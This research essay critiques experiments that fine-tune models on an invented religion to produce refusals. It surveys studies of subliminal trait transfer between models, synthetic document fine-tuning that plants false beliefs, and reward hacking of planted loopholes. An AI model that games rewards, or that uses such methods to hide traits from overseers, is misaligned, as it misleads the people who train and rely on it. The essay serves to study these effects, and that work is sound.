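Two of the three refusals that 1a3orn prints respond to insults against Gramenism. Like the pamphlet against the river religion, they are weak evidence, because the model only needed to know that Gramenism is a religion. A prohibition on lawns with a single kind of grass is much harder to guess.

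An answer that 1a3orn offers mainly as a joke may be better evidence. When a user asked for three reasons why liberal economics is false, the model produced an argument that an economy built on one standardized system will fail, as a field with one crop does when disease arrives. This applies Gramenism's doctrine of monoculture to a subject with no obvious connection to grass. Pretraining probably helped with the argument, since the user had asked for criticism and environmental writers often make the same comparison. But the model still had to connect Gramenism to markets.

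### Not knowing a doctrine and not acting on it

The model's worst mistake shows a problem with counting refusals. A user asked for a recipe for single-grain bread, which Gramenism forbids. The response included a recipe and the claim that the bread honours "the divine unity of one grain". It apparently reflected only the "unity" in "Unity in Diversity".

The score counts this as a failure to refuse, but the model was trying to act on its religion and even brought up a principle that the user hadn't mentioned. It had the doctrine wrong. The Catholic model had the correct doctrine but didn't act on it, since it condemned abortion and then listed the arguments for it anyway.

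An experimenter could separate these failures by first asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether a Gramenist may do what each forbidden request asks for. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model answers correctly for 30 of 40 requests, refuses 24 of those 30, and refuses none of the other ten. Its overall refusal rate is 60%, but it acts on the doctrine in 80% of the cases where it answered correctly. If it answered correctly for all 40 and still refused 24, the overall rate would be the same, but it would act on the doctrine in only 60% of those cases.

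1a3orn read through the failures and judged that some came from misunderstanding Gramenism, but doesn't say how many. For this reason, they expect a larger model to refuse more often. That seems likely if most of the failures resemble the bread example, but less clear if many resemble the abortion answer.

### How precise are the 80% and the 60%?

Forty questions is a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula for a confidence interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives intervals that are too narrow at this size. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p̂ on n questions is

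(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the Catholic model refused 32 of exactly 40 requests, then p̂ = 0.8 and the interval runs from about 65% to 90%.

The model without the bridge refused about 7 of 40, which gives an interval from 9% to 32%. The two intervals are far apart, so the effect of the non-moral refusals is very unlikely to be a chance result of which questions the author wrote.

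The difference between Catholicism and Gramenism is much less certain. 1a3orn doesn't say how many Gramenist requests there were. If there were also 40, a 60% rate would have an interval from 45% to 74%. Combining the two Wilson intervals then gives a gap between the creeds of roughly zero to 38 points. As in the made-up example of the two creeds, the difference doesn't measure what pretraining contributed, and 1a3orn doesn't claim that it does. The Gramenist model trained on twice as many examples, which should have reduced the gap, and one list of requests may have been harder.

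These intervals are probably still too narrow because they treat the questions as independent, but several requests about abortion or contraception are likely to succeed or fail together. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters makes the intervals less reliable. The post also includes no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much the rates would change with a different random seed.

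The judge adds more uncertainty. 1a3orn doesn't name the model that scored the answers and doesn't consider LLM judges particularly reliable, although the Catholic score matched their own impression from reading the examples. The gap between 80% and 17% would remain even if the judge misscored a fair number of answers, but the line between deflecting and accepting might not be reliable, as the abortion answer suggests.

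### "Harmful or misleading information"

The Gramenist model refused to help with the lawn on the grounds that obeying would require "outputting harmful or misleading information", without mentioning Grameus or monoculture. Its refusal to write the pamphlet used the same reason, with some doctrine added. 1a3orn points out that none of the refusals in the training data used this reason, and takes this as a sign that the model was doing more than copying.

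The phrase sounds exactly like a commercial chatbot. Mistral was founded in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so its pretraining data very probably included chatbot transcripts. If so, part of the refusal may have come from the chatbot persona that 1a3orn had designed the experiment to avoid.

The chatbot persona probably didn't supply the whole refusal. Chatbots give lawn advice every day, and an ordinary chatbot persona wouldn't treat planting a single species of grass as objectionable. Something in the fine-tuning must have led the model to do so, even if it then used a stock phrase to explain the refusal. The phrase may also come partly from the creed. 1a3orn checked the refusals for this wording, but one of the Gramenist answers they print includes a warning that monoculture foods cause "spiritual and physical harm". A model that has learned to treat monoculture as harmful could express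 that in a chatbot's language.

The chatbot persona is a more serious rival explanation for the model's refusal to write the pamphlet, since some chatbots tend to avoid ridiculing religions. A good check would be to ask the same model for a pamphlet mocking a second invented religion that it had never been trained on. If it refused that too, its refusal to mock Gramenism would be weak evidence that it had learned Gramenism in particular.

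### The comparisons that are missing

1a3orn reports no Gramenist run without the non-moral refusals. The Catholic runs suggest that the refusal rate would fall a long way without them, but it might not fall by the same amount. The model has no tradition of Gramenist refusals to draw on, so it could depend on the non-moral refusals even more.

The post also has no run that trains a model on the bridge alone, meaning ordinary questions and non-moral refusals without a creed. This may be the most important gap, because teaching a base model to refuse gibberish could also bring out refusals it had learned in pretraining. Such a run would show how many of the 40 Catholic requests the model refuses anyway. It would presumably refuse almost none of the requests about the lawn and the bread.

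The post also doesn't report how the base model handled the same requests before training, or with the doctrine in its prompt. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows how much these figures can matter. It reports how often each model made the intended cooperative choice before training, after training, and with the guiding document in the prompt of a teacher model. For Gemma-4-31B the rates were 14%, 91% and 88%, so training did about as well as the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B they were 44%, 54% and 85%. Anyone who saw only the 54% might think training had worked quite well, although most of that behaviour was present before training.

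An especially informative control would be the base model with the catechism in its prompt. Suppose it refuses 60% of the forbidden requests. Fine-tuning would still have taught the trained model the doctrine, since that model has no catechism to read at test time. But the base model could already get from doctrine to refusal, so that ability couldn't be credited to the 12,000 training examples. If the prompted model refused only 10%, much more of the ability could be credited to the training. In a related experiment, *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* implanted the belief that certain future AI systems count as moral persons, and found that a prompt alone was also effective.

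Other researchers have designed closer controls. In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) wrote the same core safety rules in four formats, including a creed-like statement of identity and a matched version without the identity, and compared the models' refusals. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes testing an engineered worldview by giving every version of the model the same amount of training by the same method and varying only the content. This test has not yet produced results, but its rule would have been useful here. A Gramenist model and a model trained on, say, an invented sport should be trained on the same number of examples and the same non-moral refusals.

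### The nearest thing to a replication

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Gramenist experiment, but several groups have studied whether training a model on assertions changes how it behaves. The effects they report vary considerably in size.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest in design, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone with a particular belief about themselves. The six beliefs were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these. The models then chose one of six replies to each new situation. In all ten models, which ranged from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the trained belief gained 14 to 24 percentage points on kinds of question the training hadn't covered.

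The training affected factual questions too. On questions that the models had got right beforehand, those trained to react as someone incapable now replied "I don't know" at roughly three to six times the rate of those trained to react as someone capable. None of the training reactions was about answering factual questions, so these models similarly carried an attitude over into action. This doesn't test an invented worldview, because pretraining data contain many examples of people who think they are incapable.

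Wu and colleagues also trained models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. Neutral training alone raised the rate at which the models chose "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, and training on the worthy belief added another 5 to 17. Without the neutral models as a control, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the belief.

Meinke and Evans found a much smaller effect in *Tell, Don't Show* (2023). They trained Llama-2 7B Chat to refuse medical questions about some parts of the body, and added written statements that chatbots should always answer questions about certain others. The statements made the model more willing to answer about those parts, but only by the equivalent of going from a 1% to a 3% chance.

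Differences between the two designs could account for this. Meinke and Evans combined their statements with demonstrations of the opposite behaviour, while nothing in the Gramenist data contradicted the creed. Their statements were also standalone text, whereas 1a3orn's model learned its creed by answering users as a believer. Wu and colleagues found that this kind of difference matters. In one model, training on reactions presented as the model's own replies shifted answers to the untrained questions by 22 points, while presenting the same sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet shifted them by 11.

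The same studies give some reason to doubt 1a3orn's expectation that larger models will generalise better. 1a3orn saw refusal rates rise between the models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, but Meinke and Evans, in another of their tasks, found surprisingly little increase between 330 million and 175 billion. In the work by Wu and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model shifted least, but those with 8, 14 and 27 billion parameters all shifted by about 19 points. A bigger model may learn Gramenism's rules about bread more accurately without becoming more inclined to act on them.

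### What this says about commercial chatbots

1a3orn calls all of these results preliminary, especially the Gramenist ones, and doesn't claim they explain why deployed models refuse requests. Showing that training on assertions can lead a model to refuse doesn't show that any particular refusal came about that way.

The reasons that deployed models give can't settle this either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of the refusals it examined offered an ethical reason, while only 1% said the model was unable to help. A model could have learned those reasons by rote, along with the refusals. 1a3orn suspects this usually happens, because companies train their models to refuse an odd mixture of things, some for ethical reasons and some for corporate ones, and a model may not be able to derive them all from a single worldview.

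## What does an invented worldview still borrow from pretraining?

A model cannot have memorised examples of an invented religion's believers, but the religion can still closely resemble well-known creeds, and the model can use those to guess whatever the fine-tuning data leaves out.

### How much of Gramenism was new?

The sample answers 1a3orn quotes from the training data would feel familiar to most churchgoers. Gramenism has a catechism and a holy book, and its believers keep food laws and end their messages with "Grass and peace". The three parts of its God stand for a hidden divine essence, its visible form, and the promise that death isn't final. The Blade falls each autumn and rises each spring. The central commandment, "Unity in diversity", is also Indonesia's national motto and a Bahá'í teaching.

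A model that has read about Judaism, Christianity and Islam already knows how believers treat commandments. The Gramenist model's refusal to help with a single-species lawn could then follow from two premises:

1. Believers won't help with what their faith forbids.
2. Gramenism forbids single-species lawns.

Pretraining supplies the first and fine-tuning supplies the second.

One reply is that applying a known pattern to new content is still learning. Someone who converts from Catholicism to Islam already knows what a religious fast is, but nobody would say this means she hasn't learned Islam. This seems right about doctrine, since the second premise was available only in the fine-tuning data. The reply gives weaker support to the broader claim that training on assertions changes how a model acts, because the step from assertion to action may rest entirely on the first premise. The Gramenist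 result is therefore good evidence that the model learned some of what Gramenists believe, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught it to act on beliefs.

### What the teacher model adds

Because DeepSeek wrote the Gramenist answers, two sets of pretraining data stand behind the student's behaviour, its own and its teacher's.

Some of what the teacher model added is easy to see. When asked whether believers should really obey the ban on monoculture foods, DeepSeek gave three reasons, including that monocultures exhaust the soil. That is ordinary farming advice, so the student learned an invented taboo together with a real argument for it.

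DeepSeek was playing a Gramenist when it wrote the answers, and it might well have refused if someone had asked it for help with a lawn. The dataset contains no such refusals, but the student could still have picked up the disposition to refuse if a model's writing carries traces of dispositions that it isn't showing.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes the standard case. A model told to love owls writes lists of numbers that differ slightly from those of a model told nothing. A student model trained on the first model's lists comes to prefer owls, although owls appear in none of them.

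*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' theory that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same parameters.

Shetty, Aden-Ali and colleagues, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, start from a different regularity, which doesn't mention parameters at all. Let s be the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation), p the user's prompt and r the response. They report that, for real language models,

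log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩,

where φ and ψ turn text into long lists of numbers and the brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. Replacing a neutral system prompt s₀ with a creed s₁ therefore changes the log-probability of any response by about ⟨φ(s₁) − φ(s₀), ψ(p, r)⟩. The difference φ(s₁) − φ(s₀) is the same whether the user asks about bread or about arithmetic, so even the arithmetic answers carry some information about the creed.

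### How the hidden signal travels

One defence is to find and remove the words or digits that carry the trait. Kim and Choi tested this on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They told a model to love a particular animal or gave it an emotion, and asked it to continue lists in formats that contain no words, such as three-digit numbers. They found the character that the model overused at some position compared with a neutral copy, banned it, and generated the lists again. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, a new overused character appeared after the first ban. Comparisons between pairs of neutral prompts produced none. When they banned every digit, the models often wrote the animal's name instead, and when they banned the name, the models wrote fragments of it.

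The numbers also varied with the animals' size and speed. Models told to love a lion or an elephant wrote more numbers of 700 and above, while those told to love a mouse or a snail wrote more below 300. Across 28 animals, body weight and top speed together explained 37% of the variation. Holding the model's internal directions for size and speed at neutral values halved the spread between animals.

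The most visible differences between the teachers' lists didn't match what the student learned. Equalising the average first digit in two teachers' lists caused no detectable drop in transfer. Banning fourteen features cut transfer to about a quarter, although 81% of the original difference in the teachers' character frequencies remained. The experimenters also replaced the activity of a small set of the teacher's attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, with activity from a neutral copy. This cut transfer by about half, while replacing the same number of random heads had no detectable effect.

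These student results come from one model, one pair of animals and one format, and the effects were small. In three baseline runs, the students' preferences for "raven" over "snail" differed by at most 0.036 in log-probability, or about 4% in the odds.

It is also unclear how much of a teacher's attitude the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment with an owl-loving teacher can't show whether the student acquires the love of owls or only a tendency to bring them up. Kim and Choi found something like the second case in teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning. These teachers promoted an animal's name about equally whether the training data expressed liking for the animal, expressed dislike or merely mentioned it. Teachers given the trait in a prompt, as DeepSeek was, did distinguish liking from disliking. If a student acquired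 only a tendency to talk about grass, that would not lead it to refuse anything.

### Teachers and students from different families

All of Kim and Choi's students started from the same base model as their teachers, whereas 1a3orn used a teacher from DeepSeek and a student from Mistral. Using different base models makes hidden transfer less likely, but the evidence conflicts on whether it prevents such transfer entirely.

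*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo teacher named tigers in 2.6% of answers, compared with 8.4% before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found slight transfer between Qwen and Llama. Students built on each model trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested letter counting. Training on a better counter's answers to unrelated requests improved a student built on the same model, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

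*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* makes the broadest comparison, varying the starting parameters, the pretraining corpus and its order, the model size and the architecture. It concludes that teacher and student don't have to share any of these for transfer to occur, and that transfer between two models can work in one direction but not the other.

Most of these experiments used numbers, while the Gramenist data were prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews earlier work and reports that traits pass between model families more readily in natural language. 1a3orn's own runs are somewhat reassuring, though. The Catholic model trained without the non-moral refusals also learned from DeepSeek playing a believer, yet it seldom refused, so whatever DeepSeek passed on unseen wasn't enough to make a student refuse reliably.

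An experimenter could test the teacher's influence more directly by changing how readily it refuses while keeping the doctrine the same. Two teachers would have the same catechism in their prompts, and one would also be told to help with any request. Both would answer the same doctrinal questions, and the experimenter would discard answers that mention the extra instruction. If the students trained on the two sets of answers refused equally often, their refusals probably didn't come from the teacher's own readiness to refuse.

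### Rewriting a familiar world

A stronger test for borrowed content starts with a familiar setting and replaces everything recognisable in it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 realistic rule systems containing planted loopholes. In one, a school district could game the system by pushing out weak students. They asked GPT-5.1 to move each system to an invented world, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance. The instructions ruled out even mild institutional words like "council", but required the rewards, constraints and effects of each action to stay the same.

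After reinforcement learning on these tasks, a Qwen model found 51.95% of the planted loopholes in the realistic versions and 52.10% in the fictional ones. The similar scores suggest that the model didn't need real-world associations to find a loophole. But when the experimenters sampled many answers without this training, the model found 44.15% in the realistic versions and 60.60% in the fictional ones. Rewriting the tasks as fiction may therefore have made the loopholes easier to spot. If so, the trained model could still have benefited from familiar wording in the realistic versions, even though its two scores were nearly equal.

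Refusals changed much more. When Liu and colleagues directly asked the model to hack the system, it refused far more often in the realistic versions, although the loopholes were the same. Tests of creeds could have a similar problem. A model might refuse more readily when the creed is Catholicism than when it is Gramenism, partly because models are already more cautious about abortion than about bread.

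An experimenter could give every Catholic doctrine, argument and prohibition an invented counterpart, and do the same for every test question. Nobody appears to have done this with a real religion. It would make the comparison between a real and an invented creed much fairer, because the two would have the same structure and level of detail. But the invented creed would still be recognisable as a religion, so it would still borrow that form from pretraining.

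### Separating a value from its usual company

A model can also appear to follow a creed when it is following something that tends to occur alongside it. The Gramenist answers share a reverent tone and a set of Latin phrases as well as a doctrine, so the trained model might be following the tone rather than the doctrine.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model learns a user's values or the superficial features that accompany them. The model sees up to 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a moral value always comes with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always choose an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that favours justice and uses informal language. The test question then swaps the features, so the model must predict whether the user will choose harm avoidance in informal language or justice in formal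 language. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, and guessing would give 0.5.

Nine models averaged 0.30, and every one scored below chance. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. More examples made almost no difference. Predictions for users who valued tradition scored highest, at 0.51.

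The models learned from examples in the prompt rather than from fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to a trained creed. Ashkinaze and colleagues also accept that predicting the value isn't always the reasonable answer. Both explanations fit the examples perfectly, and formality is easier to notice. Participants in their human checks already knew which value the user held, so there is no human score to compare with the 0.30. Still, when two explanations fit a believer's behavior equally well, an experimenter shouldn't assume that a model will pick the moral one.

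The same design would work for Gramenism. In the training data, every permitted bread could be round and every forbidden one square. The test cases would then be a square loaf of mixed grain and a round loaf of pure wheat.

### A creed that breaks the pattern

None of these designs removes the model's general expectation that believers protect what is sacred. A creed could be written so that this expectation leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the river religion taught that praise insults the rivers and that mockery keeps believers humble. A model that had learned this doctrine would decline to write a hymn but agree to write the mocking pamphlet, while a model relying on what religions are usually like would do the opposite.

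Nobody seems to have run this experiment either. Borrowed form could not easily explain a success, though the model would still be drawing on the idea that believers follow their religion's rules. A failure would be harder to interpret because the usual pattern could interfere with learning the doctrine, so the experimenter would need to check separately that the model knew it, as with the single-grain bread.

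An experimenter could also reverse the rule that believers abstain. The creed might teach that a believer must help a sinner finish the sin and then ask the sinner to plant a reed by the river. Chatbots help by default, so helping would be little evidence that the doctrine had shaped the answer, but an unprompted request to plant a reed would be good evidence.

### Checking that a creed is new

1a3orn reports no test of whether the base model already knew or could guess Gramenism's teachings. At least three methods could check this, and they detect different problems.

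One way to check for borrowing is to search the pretraining corpus, which is possible only if the corpus is public. Searching for "Gramenism" and "Grameus" would catch accidental reuse of the names but miss borrowed ideas, so the search should also cover the doctrines in ordinary words, such as a taboo on bread made from one grain. The Gramenism post has been online since September 2025, and a model pretrained on later web text may have been trained on it. Anyone repeating the experiment on a newer model should therefore invent another religion.

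The second check is to question the model about the invented names before fine-tuning. Base models readily make up answers, so a fluent description of Grameus isn't evidence that the model knows about him. The experimenter should ask the same questions about several decoy gods with equally plausible names. If the answers about Grameus are no closer to the catechism than the answers about the decoys, the model probably didn't learn about him in pretraining.

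The third check tests whether the model can guess the doctrine from the names alone. This may be the most useful check for Gramenism, because its names reveal a lot. The religion is named after grass and calls *monocultura* a sin, which is nearly enough to infer its position on lawns. Before fine-tuning the model, the experimenter could give it just the names and ask 40 yes-or-no questions about what Gramenists may do, with "yes" correct for half of them. Blind guessing would get about 20 right on average, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time.

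The results could then be used to sort the test requests by whether a model could guess the right response without fine-tuning. The request for a pamphlet mocking Gramenism would presumably count as guessable. The request for help planting a perfect lawn might depend on which names the model saw. From "Gramenism" alone, it could reasonably guess that worshippers of grass love a perfect lawn, so a fine-tuned model that refused to help plant one would have had to learn otherwise from the fine-tuning data.

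## What have fictional facts and characters shown about learning from fine-tuning?

A model can predict a lot about an invented religion because the religion resembles real ones. It can predict much less about a single made-up fact or a made-up chatbot with one odd habit. Researchers have used these smaller inventions since at least 2023 to test what a model learns from its fine-tuning data.

### Chatbots that existed only in descriptions

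Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots for *Taken out of context*, including the German-speaking Pangolin mentioned earlier. Aardvark answers a country's name with that country's international calling code, and Albatross answers every question incorrectly. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then gave each model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would.

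To succeed, the model has to do what the experimenters call out-of-context reasoning, which means recalling and using something from the training data that the prompt doesn't mention. Here the prompt contains just the name "Pangolin", and the model has to answer in German without being instructed to and without writing out any reasoning first. The experimenters were concerned that a model that had read about a safety test in pretraining might use that knowledge to pass it.

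They first trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of each description, but it replied correctly at most 6% of the time. Without this training it scored 2%, and they attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Demonstrations of three other chatbots' tasks didn't help without the paraphrases.

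The 17% is an average over seven tasks, so a model that had mastered one chatbot's task and learned nothing about the others would score 14%. The best model scored 9% on a harder version, in which the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example by the company that made it, and the model had to combine facts from two documents. Yet with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German more than half the time, and that task alone would add at least 7 points to the average.

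Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, but they improved much less at acting on them. The Catholic model's answers about abortion showed a similar gap.

The same work includes a good matched control. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on all the descriptions and another on the same data without those of Pangolin, a difference of less than 10%. They then trained both by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

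R = sentiment + 10 × (1 if the reply is in German, otherwise 0),

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 steps, the first model was answering in German 88% of the time, while the second never discovered the larger reward. This is strong evidence that the descriptions caused the difference.

The control can't show that either model learned a new behaviour, because LLaMA could already write German. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were familiar from pretraining and that new tasks would be a harder test.

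Later, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested the reverse inference, from a chatbot's replies to its name. After training on descriptions alone, GPT-4o could name at least one fictitious chatbot from its typical replies. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored could raise or lower that tendency, even though they contained no demonstrations. However, Claude is a real system, so pretraining data may already have described it.

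### Invented events in ordinary prose

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built *FictionalQA*, a dataset for separating a fact from the words and style used to express it. They had GPT-4o write short premises for made-up events, and put some unusual words and a year in each prompt to increase variety. GPT-4o expanded each premise into a structured outline of people, places and other details. It then used each outline to write news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and wrote questions about those documents.

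The experimenters avoided science fiction and fantasy because ordinary prose makes the experiment resemble normal training. The content is still invented, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in pretraining. As a further check, they gave GPT-4o each question without the document and used only the questions it couldn't answer.

A model can memorise such documents in three ways. It can learn the exact wording, which the experimenters tested by giving it the start of a document and asking for the last 50 tokens. It can learn the facts, which lets it answer questions in different words. Or it can learn the style, including recurring phrases and the typical structure of an answer. To tell these apart, the experimenters kept different sets of documents out of training: some documents about every event, all documents in one style, or every document about a third of the events.

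During training, 5% of the examples were fiction and the rest were ordinary web text. Models trained on the outlines soon memorised them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, while those trained on the varied documents improved more. Berglund and colleagues had seen much the same with their 300 identical copies, so repeating a short statement of a worldview many times is probably a poor way to teach it.

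The held-out events provide the most important result for leakage. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.9% to 45.3% on multiple-choice questions about events in its training data, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about events absent from that data. The two gains differ by half a point, with a standard error of about 1.7 points even if every question is independent. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from something other than learning about the particular event.

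Some of the improvement came from flaws in the answer choices. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in almost a third of the questions, often where it made no sense, and over a quarter of the newly correct answers came from questions where the model had originally picked it. Training on many stories by GPT-4o may also have helped, because a model could learn the kinds of names and plots GPT-4o tends to use. One question about an entrepreneur, for example, offered Lila Sorvino, Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott as possible answers.

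Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained a model on web text alone, and it didn't improve. With only this control, they could have attributed the whole gain to learned facts. Results on the held-out events showed that the gain came mostly from general patterns learned from the fictional data.

An equivalent control for Gramenism would be a second religion, written by the same teacher from a similar catechism. If a model trained only on Gramenism also got better at answering questions about the second religion, it would have learned something about how DeepSeek generates religions.

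### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Instead of describing a character, an experimenter can surround a claim with the kinds of documents that would exist if it were true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and summarise it as a set of key facts.
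2. For each key fact, have a language model list the kinds of documents that might mention it, and think of several specific documents of each kind.
3. Have the model write the documents, with the universe context in its prompt.
4. Have it criticise and rewrite each document to make it more realistic and consistent.
5. Fine-tune the target model on the documents, usually about 40,000 of them, as if they were more pretraining text.

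*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* recommends generating about five documents first, reading them, and correcting the universe description until they come out well.

Consistency seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting the drafts greatly strengthened the fine-tuned model's belief. They then found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts hadn't received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted that context. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

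They tested three groups of four false claims. The first group concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its pretraining data end. The second concerned earlier events, such as that twelve nations were bidding for the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. The third contained "egregiously false" claims, including that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that cakes need frozen butter and an oven at 450 degrees.

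After fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved as if it believed all but the most implausible false claims. In the strictest test, it read descriptions of the true and false versions and judged which was more likely. Its belief in the false version was weaker for each less plausible group of claims. After training on the inverse cube law, Haiku used it to solve a physics problem, but recognised it as false when shown it alongside the true law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of these results, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs.

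Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes chose the false version of events after its pretraining cutoff, probably because the experimenters had picked surprising true events. For example, President Trump announced a $500 billion AI project called Stargate, and the false version was a $5 billion project called Gateway. A model trained on text that mentions neither project could reasonably assign the smaller sum a higher probability.

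Wang and colleagues also tried putting the false universe context in the prompt instead of training on it. Prompting worked at least as well as fine-tuning for the plausible claims, but much worse for the egregious ones. Fine-tuning on documents therefore had the clearest advantage over prompting where the model already had a strong prior.

### New content and contradictory content

Pretraining data contains a lot about gravity, so a model fine-tuned on a false inverse cube law has to override an answer it already learned. An event after the model's cutoff is new information, with no stored answer to override.

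Models can be slow to learn new content. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, which used the medical codes mentioned earlier, the model had stopped learning partly known codes by the tenth pass through the data but was still learning unfamiliar ones up to the twentieth. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on new individuals learned about them slowly, while its knowledge of individuals from pretraining deteriorated quickly. The model also began giving confident wrong answers as soon as it started to learn.

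A model can learn a claim that contradicts its pretraining and still not use it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) examined models trained on claims such as that the official language of Japan is Swedish. Some gave the trained answer when they replied immediately, but when they reasoned step by step, they recalled the claim, labelled it fictional, and went back to what they had learned in pretraining.

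*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions with a premise in the prompt. When the premise added information, models answered 60% to 75% of questions correctly, and fine-tuning raised this to about 90%. When the premise contradicted what they had already learned, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning barely helped.

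New content isn't always easier, however. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. It often did for facts that contradicted what it knew, at least on questions about their consequences. It did worse on events after its cutoff, because it tended to attribute those to the prompt.

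The two kinds can also produce the same score in a test before training. The facts in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) deliberately conflict with existing knowledge, and the original model answered only 4% of the questions correctly. A model with no information about the subject might score the same. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by asking each question many times. A model with no information will probably give a variety of guesses, while one with conflicting knowledge will keep giving the same conflicting answer.

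Contradictory content can also have side effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of datasets that differed only in one fact. Training on the true versions did not change the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but training on the false versions could raise it. Across twelve facts, misalignment was higher when a probe of the model's activations still favoured the truth more strongly after training, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. A fact about Pluto was the one exception.

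They also compared two ways of generating the false data. In one, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. In the other, they gave it a coherent account of a world where the fact was true. Training on the second kind of data caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts, and the fine-tuned model usually still came to believe the false version. An experimenter who taught a creed as a list of bare assertions might therefore cause some general bad behaviour and mistake it for the creed's influence.

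For these reasons, a false fact about gravity can't stand in for an invented doctrine as a control. Most creeds contain some claims that are new to a model and others that contradict what most text implies. The river religion's holy days would be new, for example, but its claim that rivers are persons is a contradiction of this kind. A comparison between Catholicism and Gramenism should match their doctrines on how much they contradict such text, as well as on length and detail.

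### What the control datasets revealed

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* is an independent study of synthetic document fine-tuning on Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used three of the egregious claims from Wang and colleagues: the bad baking advice, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that mathematical results depend on where you are. It also fine-tuned the larger model on three control datasets.

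To test whether training disturbed how the model represents truth in general, the study used a probe to estimate how strongly the model represented each of 40 simple statements as true. One statement was "The Great Wall of China is in China." The gap in the table is the average estimate for true statements minus the average for false ones, so a smaller gap means the probe separated them less well.

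| Training data (8-billion model) | Examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 |
| False: baking advice | 40,000 | 0.78 |
| False: new dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics varies by place | 80,000 | 0.67 |
| Control: dialogues about booking trips | 80,000 | 0.88 |
| Control: conversations with an assistant | 80,000 | 0.89 |
| Control: mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.75 |

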